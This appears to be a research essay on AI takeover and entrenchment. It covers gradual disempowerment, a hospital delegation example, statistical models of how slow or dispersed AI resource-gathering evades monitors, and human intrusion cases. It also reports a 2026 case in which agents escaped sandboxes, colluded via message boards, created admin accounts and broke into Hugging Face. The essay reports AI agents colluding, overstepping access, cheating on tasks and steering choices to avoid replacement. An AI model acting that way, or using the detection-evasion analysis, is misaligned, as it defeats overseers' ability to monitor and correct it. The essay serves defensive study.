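### Knowing when to move

An AI that misjudges its chance of success can badly miscalculate whether to wait. Suppose its true chance of success now is 0.1 but it believes it is 0.5. With r at 0.5, it thinks acting now is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.45, so it acts and will probably fail. Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. both found models overestimating their chances of success in their own work, which makes early attempts more likely for now.

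States with experienced generals also start wars they would have done better to postpone. Goldstein expects such information failures to be especially likely between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. People could make the opposite mistake and think they can still stop an AI when they can't.

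It is less clear how long this will last. An AI capable enough to have a real chance of taking over might be good at judging most things, including its own odds. But developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, and few of those tasks involve deciding how long to wait or how much to trust a successor, so a model could be excellent at planning a software project and still be poor at making plans that extend past its own replacement.

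An AI also has to estimate r itself, which requires finding out when and how its developer replaces models. Agents have already looked into this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that OpenAI's agents systematically investigated "their own mortality" over the summer. Such investigations leave traces that people could look for, but curiosity about shutdown does not prove that an AI plans to avoid it.

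### Holding back together

Recent evidence that AIs can cooperate without their developer's knowledge is much stronger. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three secret groups of agents at OpenAI over three months, each forming after the previous one collapsed, and says staff knew little about the scale of the activity. Yudkowsky and colleagues say some agents took self-sacrificial action. At least for these agents, that counts against the objection that each copy would put its own survival first.

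OpenAI had encouraged some of this by training a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task felt impossible. The agents also cooperated to do things such as cheat on tasks and get internet access, whereas a treacherous turn would require them to hold back from such behavior together, perhaps for years.

Waiting is harder for a large group. If each of a hundred copies has an independent 1% chance of acting too soon, the chance that they all wait is only 37%. With a thousand copies, at least one will almost certainly act too soon. But if the copies all make the same decision, the chance that they all wait is 99%, however many there are.

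Patel traces the start of the first group to a message board. Agents that have to exchange messages leave messages that people can find, but copies that each conclude independently that they should wait would not need to send any.

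## The case that gradual entrenchment would never look like an attempt

An AI may become entrenched without ever doing something it shouldn't. People could hand it one task after another, each for a good reason and with proper approval, until they can no longer take the tasks back. A monitor that looks for broken rules would not detect this, because no rules would have been broken. This possibility falls outside both the hopeful view and the patient-AI view, which assume that an AI eventually does something it shouldn't and differ on when.

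Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this could happen, one of which requires no AI that wants power. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and worse at the goals behind them, such as fewer actual crimes. For a while people notice the difference and improve the measure. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct by reasoning, so people leave the correcting to trial and error as well, using another measurable target. Law enforcement run this way might end up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures while its figures look excellent.

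Christiano expects plenty of early unease in this world, and perhaps popular movements for reform. But people really would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed people would disagree about whether things were going badly. There might never be a "discrete point" at which most of them agreed, so people would understand the problem late or not at all.

Christiano's other story does involve AIs that seek influence. Training favours whatever scores well, and an AI that wants influence has a reason to score well, because scoring well gains it more influence. If developers remove every AI that looks power-hungry, they keep the ones that look helpful, including any that look helpful but aren't. Each of these AIs may be calculating, but nobody has to plan the overall result.

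Suppose one in a hundred of a company's agents seeks influence and gets slightly better ratings because it pays more attention to them. Every quarter, managers shift work towards the better-rated agents, so an influence-seeker's workload grows by 10% relative to an honest agent's. After five years the influence-seekers do about 6% of the work, and after twelve and a half years they do 54%, but the records show only managers rewarding good performance.

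This story could end visibly, with many automated systems failing together during a war or another crisis. Christiano thinks people might get no clear warning before then, partly because they may be good at fixing small failures before any grow into medium-sized ones. One reason for hope is that developers train models by modifying successful ones a little at a time, so a model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

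An audit could in principle find the model's hidden aim in the story about influence, but the model has no hidden aim in the story about measurement.

### Losing influence without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about measurement to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US national output, consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and strikes, boycotts and perhaps votes lose much of their force. They compare this to states that live off oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

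Gradual entrenchment can happen without any AI scheming. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Workers stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take over those jobs. Institutions might restrain one another, but that can just shift the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their support.

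Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, the trigger is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which everyone would notice, but too late. The process Kulveit describes doesn't need a trigger.

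Kasirzadeh proposes addressing decisive risks through central oversight of advanced AI development, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data. These bodies would need to know how much accumulated damage is too much. Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to other work, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding them as an open research question.

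### A hospital hands over its rotas

A reader responding to *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios. A hypothetical hospital is easier to follow than a civilisation. It employs six people to draw up staff rotas, four to order supplies and two to check samples of the rotas and orders.

A hospital might first have an AI write its staff rotas. The rotas have fewer gaps than before, and the operations manager approves each one, so the log contains only approved rotas. Three of the six schedulers move to other jobs, and the other three handle exceptions.

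A year later the AI takes over purchasing. It already has the schedule of operations, so it can have supplies arrive the day before each one, and the hospital turns a storeroom it no longer needs into a ward. The log lists orders from approved suppliers, within a budget the finance director has signed.

After another year, the board looks at the cost of review. The two reviewers check 1,000 entries a month at $10 per entry. When people did the work, 5% of entries contained an error that would have cost $500, so $10,000 of review prevented $25,000 in losses. The AI gets one entry in a thousand wrong, so the same review now prevents $500 in losses. The board reasonably gives the review to the AI too, and the log now contains a monthly report that lists no exceptions.

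*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which checking an AI's work becomes less useful as the AI becomes more reliable, and unused skills decay, which makes further delegation more attractive. The board's calculation left out the value of having people who still know how to do the work.

Meanwhile, two of the remaining schedulers leave. Seven months after the board's decision, the last person who has built a full rota by hand retires, and a manager decides not to fill the post.

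The board would accept up to six weeks of cancelled routine surgery to go back to working without the AI.

| Month | Event | What the records show | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI takes over rotas | Rotas approved by the operations manager | 1 week |
| 12 | AI takes over purchasing | Orders within the signed budget | 3 weeks |
| 24 | AI takes over review | Reports with no exceptions | 5 weeks |
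| 31 | Last experienced scheduler retires | A retirement, in the personnel files | 14 weeks |

When people stopped checking in month 24, the hospital lost the only reviewers who regularly saw the rotas and the orders side by side. It could still have gone back with a level of disruption it would accept. By month 31 it no longer could, because retirement had left nobody to teach the replacements. The AI's logs don't record this, and no one would think to report a retirement as an AI incident.

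Someone at the hospital can still switch the AI off. The step from level 3 to level 4 on the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale depends on whether people could reverse the situation in theory. The hospital could still do so in theory long after it had stopped being practical.

Switching the AI off would not bring the schedulers back. *AI Debris* (2026), which is about what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that organisations often mistakenly expect lost abilities to return once the system is gone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that beginners learn a trade by doing its routine tasks, which are the ones most likely to be given to an AI. The hospital has therefore also lost its way of training new schedulers.

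On the scale of a whole economy, the AIs themselves might stop people from taking back the work they had delegated. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. Over time, people in this scenario would be unable to reverse the delegation, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want them to.

### Drift and steering

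The AI in the hospital example doesn't need to want anything. But suppose it would rather not be replaced, and whenever two suppliers are equally good, it picks the one the hospital would find harder to deal with on its own. Each order is still within budget and the log looks much the same, but the hospital might reach its limit in month 20 instead of month 31.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses a similar problem with an AI that can only give advice. In the model, reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It grows with use and fades with disuse:

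new reliance = (1 − d) × old reliance + g × (1 − old reliance)

Here g is how strongly a piece of advice builds reliance and d is how fast reliance fades. If g is 5% and d is 1%, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 38% of the time after ten rounds and 80% after fifty. If the AI's flattery raises g to 10%, the person follows the advice 63% of the time after ten rounds.

Advice can build reliance even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway, so someone checking each answer for undue influence would find nothing wrong. Oberman shows that an AI rewarded only for approval can do best by building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the incentive appears when sessions lengthen from fifteen rounds to sixteen. An external limit on the AI's influence would restrict how much control the person loses, and frequent memory resets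 could remove the incentive, but neither would undo any steering the AI had already done.

To find drift, the hospital has to examine itself and ask how hard it would be to go back, whereas finding steering requires it to examine the AI's choices. It could give the same decisions to an unrelated AI and check whether the differences between the two AIs' choices tend to make the first one harder to replace. It could also tell the AI in some tests that a replacement is coming and check whether its choices change. Either test would need statistics to distinguish many small leanings from ordinary variation.

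Measuring a hospital's dependence on its scheduling AI would reveal the damage, but not whether the hospital drifted into it or the AI steered it there. If the hospital only drifted, it can train some schedulers and keep the AI, but if the AI steered it, the AI's other work is suspect too.

### Trial reversals

The most direct way to measure dependence is to try doing without the AI. Twice a year, the hospital could draw up a week's rotas and orders by hand and use the results to estimate how long going back would take. By month 24, it would have seen the estimate rise from one week to five, with a limit of six. It could also track how many people can build a rota by hand, so that the last scheduler's retirement would set off an alarm. To measure the switching cost, it could get a quote for moving to another supplier's AI.

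Such trials also give people practice, which slows the loss they measure. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AIs, recommends that teams record every task they delegate and why. It also recommends making it routine and free of stigma to take work back, because organisations under pressure to be productive tend to delegate more and more.

A trial can be too easy to reveal much about purchasing, for example if staff have a month's notice and the supplies have already arrived. The hospital also shouldn't depend on the AI's help during the trial, since an AI that was steering the hospital would have a reason to make the trial go badly. Trials also cost money that a competing hospital may choose not to spend.

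Nobody can run a trial reversal on a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indirect measures instead, such as AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AIs, and how much money AIs spend without supervision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests tracking such changes over time, but warns that people might cede authority before they detect the loss.

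Researchers, including two who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, have begun to measure the effects on individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. It found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one in a thousand. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users giving ratings may have changed.

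Users gave these conversations more approval than average, which is worrying if Oberman is right about what approval rewards. But Sharma and colleagues looked at one conversation at a time, so they could not track whether anyone's reliance grew. They also don't count every lost skill as disempowerment, so their definition excludes a sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars.

### Could people still turn back?

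Competition might correct some of this. A rival company could offer the hospital a better AI and pay for the move, which would end the first AI's position and any steering it had done to protect it. But the hospital would still depend on an AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) presents a model in which, once an AI does a job more cheaply than a person, allowing for risk, the work doesn't go back to the person unless something else changes, such as regulation or the person's skills. Competition is therefore a better remedy for steering than for drift.

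The law could change those conditions, for example by requiring hospitals to employ some people who can work without the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that hold back may fall behind. A rule about keeping two schedulers might be cheap enough to last, but a ban on AI purchasing probably wouldn't be.

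Critics doubt that the process would go unopposed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as writers' unions have done by fighting for limits on the use of AI. Countries have different institutions, so Jedlička expects some to take different paths and some trends to reverse. Other critics point out that England's kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded.

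People are most likely to resist when they can see what they are losing. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, but the hospital's schedulers moved on or retired, and nobody had much to protest. Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it, and concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that culture could become more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive, but suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge. Some critics expect people to ask trustworthy AIs where an arrangement is leading, and to change course if they don't like the answer. The hospital could have asked in month 24, but it had no particular reason to.

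People can also depend on an AI without losing what matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On that view, the hospital may be fine as long as it can still change what the AI does for it. Testing this would be much easier than testing a full reversal. The hospital could ask for something the AI has not been providing, such as shorter night shifts, and check whether the staff get them.

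## Whether patience and dispersal defeat detection

If an AI entrenches itself slowly enough, each day of its activity can look ordinary even though the total is not, and careful monitoring might find nothing to investigate. But moving slowly limits how much the AI can gain in a given time, and a simple statistical model gives a rough estimate of that limit.

### A slow drift in a noisy record

Suppose a company records how much computing time an AI agent uses each day. The amount varies for ordinary reasons with a standard deviation of 1 unit, so about two days in three fall within 1 unit of the average. The agent then starts setting aside computing time for itself, which raises its average use by d units a day. If its plan requires 100 units, the agent needs 100/d days to accumulate them.

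The company can add up all those days and compare the total with what it would expect from an honest agent. The total will be about 100 units too high. The innocent variation adds up as well, but high days partly cancel low ones, so over T days it grows only to √T. The strength of the evidence is the excess divided by this variation:

100 / √(100/d) = √(100d) standard deviations

If the company accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, which means accusing one honest agent in a hundred, it should raise the alarm when the total is more than about 2.33 standard deviations above the average for honest agents.

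| Extra use per day (d) | Days to reach 100 units | Strength of evidence | Chance of catching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 standard deviations | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 80% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 standard deviation | 9% |

Slowing down helps the agent because the evidence it leaves each day is proportional to the square of the amount it takes that day. If it takes a tenth as much per day, it leaves a hundredth as much evidence per day. It needs ten times as many days to take the same total, so it leaves a tenth as much evidence overall.

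But 10,000 days is more than 27 years, and a developer will usually replace a model long before that. To collect 100 units in a single year, the agent would have to take 0.27 units a day, and the company would catch it 99.8% of the time. If it took only 20 units that year, the company would catch it 10% of the time. A short-lived AI can therefore entrench itself only a little without much risk, unless its successors continue its work.

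If the point of no return comes at 50 units instead of 100, the company has only 500 days to catch the agent in the middle row, and its chance of doing so falls to 46%.

The model also overstates the company's chances, because it assumes that the company knows exactly how much an honest agent would use. If the company has to estimate this from one year of records made before the drift began, its chance of catching the agent in the middle row falls from 80% to 24%, and its chance of catching the slowest agent falls from 9% to under 2%, barely above the false alarm rate. It would still catch the fastest agent almost every time. If honest use is also growing because business is good, a slow drift may be impossible to distinguish from that growth.

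### The square-root law

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved a closely related result about secret radio messages in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012). Alice wants to send Bob a message over a noisy channel, while a warden called Willie listens only to find out whether she is transmitting. Alice can hide her signal in the noise by transmitting at very low power. In n uses of the channel, she can send a number of bits roughly proportional to √n. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

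Bash and colleagues measure Willie's performance by adding his chance of a false alarm to his chance of missing a transmission. Willie can score 1 without listening, for example by never raising the alarm, so Alice is well hidden if the lowest score he can achieve is close to 1. By the same measure, the company in the drift example scores 0.92 against the slowest agent and 0.21 against the agent in the middle row.

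The drift example follows the same square-root rule. An agent that keeps its risk of detection at 9% can take √T units in T days, so waiting four times as long only doubles the amount it can take. It can take 10 units in 100 days or 100 units in 10,000 days.

The law also helps defenders. If they can double the amount an AI must take to reach the point of no return, for example by keeping better backups, an AI that won't accept a higher risk of detection has to wait four times as long. This protection isn't permanent, because an AI with unlimited time could eventually take any amount.

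The theorem is about messages, so it applies most directly to an AI that leaves hidden instructions for later models. It requires the sender and receiver to share a secret in advance, which an AI and its successor might not have. A similar law covers steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary files such as images.

### When slowness doesn't help

The drift model assumes that an AI can make its steps as small as it likes, but many steps towards entrenchment, such as creating an account, can't be made smaller. If creating an account moves some record by 5 standard deviations in a day, a test with a 1% false alarm rate will flag that day 99.6% of the time, however slowly the AI does everything else.

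A slow agent also needs noise to hide in. Bash and colleagues point out that Alice could hide nothing from Willie if his channel had no noise. Some company records have almost none. The list of accounts with administrator rights should match the list of people who are supposed to have them, so a single extra name would justify a question. If the agent's computing use varied by 0.1 units a day instead of 1, the company would catch even the slowest agent almost every time. Cutting the noise to a tenth improves detection as much as collecting a hundred times as many days of data, so a company may gain more from giving its agents fixed budgets than from studying a noisy record for longer.

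Willie only listens, but a company could also cancel every credential once a year and reissue only those that somebody can justify, or wipe any stored computing time that nobody claims. The slowest agent collects less than 4 units in a year, so an annual clear-out would keep it far below 100 even if nobody noticed it. This would prevent entrenchment rather than detect it, and it works only on things that people can reset; a hospital, for example, can't recover its lost schedulers by cancelling passwords.

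### Many accounts instead of many years

An AI that is short of time could spread its activity over many accounts instead of many days. Suppose the AI takes 1 unit a day for 100 days, as in the first row of the table, but splits this evenly across ten accounts, taking 0.1 units a day from each. Each account varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The company keeps its overall false alarm rate at 1%, however many accounts it examines.

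| Where the agent takes the 100 units | How the company examines the records | Chance of catching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 account | On its own | almost 100% |
| 10 accounts | Each one separately | 17% |
| 10 accounts | The 10 added together | 80% |
| 10 accounts among 1,000 | All 1,000 added together | 2% |

Pooling the ten records restores most of the company's lost chance of detecting the agent, because the small excesses add up while the innocent variation partly cancels. The company then has an 80% chance, the same as against an agent that drew on one account for 1,000 days, but this agent finishes in 100 days. So replacing models often is a much better defence against patience than against dispersal.

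Pooling also requires the company to know which accounts belong together. In the last row, the company pools every account, and the innocent variation of 990 unrelated accounts hides the signal. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports results from simulated traffic with a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one. Connecting evidence across accounts raised the share of harmful campaigns that a monitor caught from 55% to 66% at the same false alarm rate.

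Dispersal also creates risks for the AI. Each new account gives somebody another chance to catch it, and one exposed account can lead investigators to the rest. Some records, such as a monthly computing bill, cover all the accounts together, including those that nobody thought to connect.

Defenders are worst off when the traces are split among different organisations. Each has a weak signal it could easily explain away, and nobody is in a position to combine the signals.

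### A thousand false alarms

When bad sessions are rare, most alerts can be false alarms even if each bad session is fairly easy to recognise. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a month, and ten of them are part of an attempt at entrenchment. Its monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and 0.1% of innocent ones. It will flag 9 bad sessions and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

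The monitor would flag about 1,000 sessions in a month even if none were bad. At half an hour each, checking them all would take one person about three months. The company also can't tell from the number of alerts whether anything is wrong, because that number would vary by about 32 from month to month just by chance.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. If it caught all ten bad sessions, the company would have 10 real alerts among 1,010. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would help far more, leaving 9 real alerts among about 109. A second monitor, equally good and with independent errors, could recheck the flagged sessions and leave about 8 real alerts and 1 false one. But if the two monitors made so many of the same mistakes that the second cleared only half of the false alarms, about 500 would remain.

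The company has a better chance of detection if the bad sessions all belong to one attempt, because it then needs to find only one of them. If it has time to check 100 of the 1,009 alerts and picks them at random, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the 100 is real.

Alerts that probably have an innocent cause are easier to take seriously when they are quick to check. In late November 2020, an alert at the security company FireEye showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia, 2021). Staff followed up anyway and found that an intruder, not the employee, had registered the phone.

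### Four patient intrusions

FireEye had stumbled on part of a campaign that was already more than a year old. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, dates the start to September 2019. Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, and did a dry run with test code. From February 2020 it hid code in the company's software updates, and nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation, and by mid-December they had traced the break-in to SolarWinds.

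Others had seen signs of the campaign earlier. The US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running SolarWinds software in late May 2020 but did not realise what it had found, according to *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier on Security, 2023). The security firm Volexity had also come across the campaign without knowing its extent, according to an article by the journalist Kim Zetter quoted in *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* (Dissent, 2023). In August a unit of the Commerce Department scanned the file that contained the backdoor (a hidden way in), but Krebs on Security (2021) found it unclear what, if anything, the unit's staff did about it.

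After the first notice, it took more than six months for anyone to understand the break-in correctly, which was too late to prevent the spying. FireEye, Microsoft and another company disabled the hidden code, but Mandia said this did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered. Most of the victims learned about the break-in from someone else.

The attack on XZ Utils involved a kind of patience that the drift model doesn't cover. XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems use, and an unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the start of the attack to October 2021, when someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, and then more. Other people, probably invented, complained that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. By the end of 2022,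 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on an affected computer.

Most of Jia Tan's early improvements seem fine even in retrospect. For more than two years, anyone reviewing the code would have seen a helpful contributor, because Jia Tan really was contributing. No statistical test on that record could have revealed the plan. An AI that did honest work until people trusted it with more access would leave the same kind of record, and people would have to catch it when it first used that access for something else.

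Andres Freund found the xz backdoor after noticing that logins used a lot of processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The backdoor had lengthened a login attempt from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, traced the cause and alerted Linux developers on 28 March, about five weeks after the backdoor first appeared. According to *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, from the news site LWN, people apparently caught it before anyone could exploit it.

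A half-second delay was enough to expose the XZ Utils backdoor because a computer normally takes almost the same time to do the same job, so there was little variation to hide it. In late February another developer had proposed a change to Linux that would have cut XZ Utils off from the login program. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this made the attacker hurry, which may also have helped detection. Still, the discovery depended on one person's curiosity, which would be hard to rely on as a defence.

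Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, is the closest human parallel to AI entrenchment, because it seeks lasting access more than information. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners concluded in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group was preparing to disrupt services such as power and water in a future crisis. It had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Once inside, it used legitimate accounts and did very little.

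The group still had to return to the same organisations over several years to check that its access worked and to steal current passwords. In one case it probably copied the database of accounts from three servers over four years. When defenders keep changing their systems, an intruder has to work to maintain its access, which gives the defenders more chances to find it.

One of the victims was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* reports that the hackers had been in its systems since February 2023, and that the utility found out when the FBI called just before Thanksgiving that year. The utility then changed its network so that what the hackers had learned would no longer help them. If that worked, the hackers were detected in time, but only because another organisation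 knew what to look for.

Human spies can go undetected far longer. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he would have had to retire, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). The FBI identified him from a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported the inspector general's conclusion that Hanssen had escaped detection less through his own skill than through the FBI's failings. An AI would not need to be brilliant to benefit from similar failings.

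### How long intruders usually last

The security firm Mandiant publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before being detected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard about it from outside in the rest.

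Mandiant links the overall rise to intruders who stay longer on devices such as routers, which often lack the usual monitoring records. One backdoor of this kind remained in place for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the backdoor, they could no longer tell how the intruder had got in or how far the damage went.

Keeping logs for only a short time would also make a slow drift much harder to find. In the drift example, the company had an 80% chance of catching an agent that took 0.1 units a day for 1,000 days. If it could look back only 90 days, it would have to test eleven separate stretches instead of one long record. At the same overall false alarm rate, its chance of catching the agent would fall to about 15%. Storage is cheap compared with most security measures, so this weakness seems easy to fix.

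### The intruders nobody found

All these figures leave out intruders nobody has caught. If investigators had missed as many intrusions as they found, the median dwell time for all intrusions would be at least as long as the longest known case, instead of 14 days. Nobody knows how many they have missed. When reporters asked US officials how many victims Volt Typhoon had, the officials said any figure was probably an underestimate.

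A record of known spies has the same gap. Until a few years ago, it would not have included Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia. Rocha had worked for Cuba since at least 1981, according to the broadcaster DW, and the US Justice Department described more than four decades of betrayal when he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. An estimate of how long spies go undetected, based on the known cases, would have been too low, partly because it left out people like him.

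The gap is worst for recent years. An intruder who entered a network in 2024 and will stay for five years can't yet be counted as a five-year case. So the record is good evidence that patient intruders can last for years and that chance or outside help often exposes them, but we can't reliably estimate from it what share of them get caught.

### How AIs differ from human intruders

Because a model is in use for only a short time, it has to take larger steps than a human intruder, but people also have less time to learn what is normal for it. If the agent had to collect its 100 units in 180 days, a company that knew its normal behaviour exactly would catch it almost every time. With only 30 days of clean records, the company would catch it 69% of the time, and if the agent started on its first day, the company would have no clean records.

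Developers can make up for this in two ways that spy-catchers can't. They can run the same model through the same situation a thousand times in an afternoon, which might give them as much data as watching one agent for three years. They can also record everything an agent does on their systems, while the FBI saw only part of Hanssen's life. These advantages depend on the model behaving in tests as it does in real work, and on somebody examining the records.

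Dispersal is much easier for an AI than for a human spy, because one model can run in ten thousand sessions at once. But the copies are similar, so when people discover a move that one copy has made, they can search every other session for it.

AIs may also act too fast to need patience. Criminal groups often specialise, with one group breaking in and a second doing the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a company takes two weeks to find an intruder, an AI that could entrench itself irreversibly within a day would succeed before the company found it.

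Detection in the human cases also depended heavily on outsiders. The FBI warned the utility in Littleton, and a former Russian officer sold the file on Hanssen. An AI acting for its own reasons has no foreign handler who might defect, so its operators would have to find the evidence in their own records or hear about it from others whose systems it had accessed.

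## The 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents kept footholds for weeks

In July 2026 OpenAI needed both its own records and Hugging Face's to find out what its agents had been doing. On 19 July its security software flagged odd activity inside the company. The next day OpenAI compared information with Hugging Face, which had just dealt with a break-in, and realised that its own agents were probably responsible. By then agents had been leaving traces in OpenAI's systems for three months.

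OpenAI published a technical report with times for the main events, and Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved during the break-in. Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one particular weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but all could download software from a shared package store inside OpenAI. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

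### From a stray file to a break-in

The earliest known trace is a file that an agent wrote to the package store on 20 April. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, using the store as a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same password, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

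By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet through the store. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the message board, but the board stayed up for almost six more weeks.

On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store and created two accounts there nine minutes apart, one with "admin" in its name. By 29 June they had a clear technical foothold and were running their own code on the store.

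On 27 June OpenAI's security software flagged agents scanning its internal network. The staff on call traced this to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other systems. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept their administrator accounts for another eight days and then overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it, staff noticed unusual activity, and on 5 July they found an unauthorised account and the agents' code. They took the store offline the same day.

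A rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, with the shared password removed and the known weak points blocked. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Between then and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Around 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found working passwords that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and on 11 July the agents got into the company's own systems. Over the next two days they ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between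 9 and 13 July, or more than 160 an hour.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found the break-in with software that uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise. It knew that AI agents were behind the attack but not whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

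OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the break-in. After the alert on 19 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that agents had stored on another company's service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this reply is how OpenAI found out.

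### How long each step took

The table uses the published times to show how long people took to notice, understand and end each move, counted in calendar days from the date of the move.

| What the agents did | Date | Days until people noticed | Days until people understood | Days until it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the first message board | 12 May | About 14 | 46 | 55 |
| Reached the internet through the store | 26 May | About 0 | Unclear | 41 |
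| Created two administrator accounts | 26 June | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Started the second message board | 8 July | 11 or 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | About 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Stole the key for making administrator passes | 13 July | 6 | 7 or more | 7 or more |

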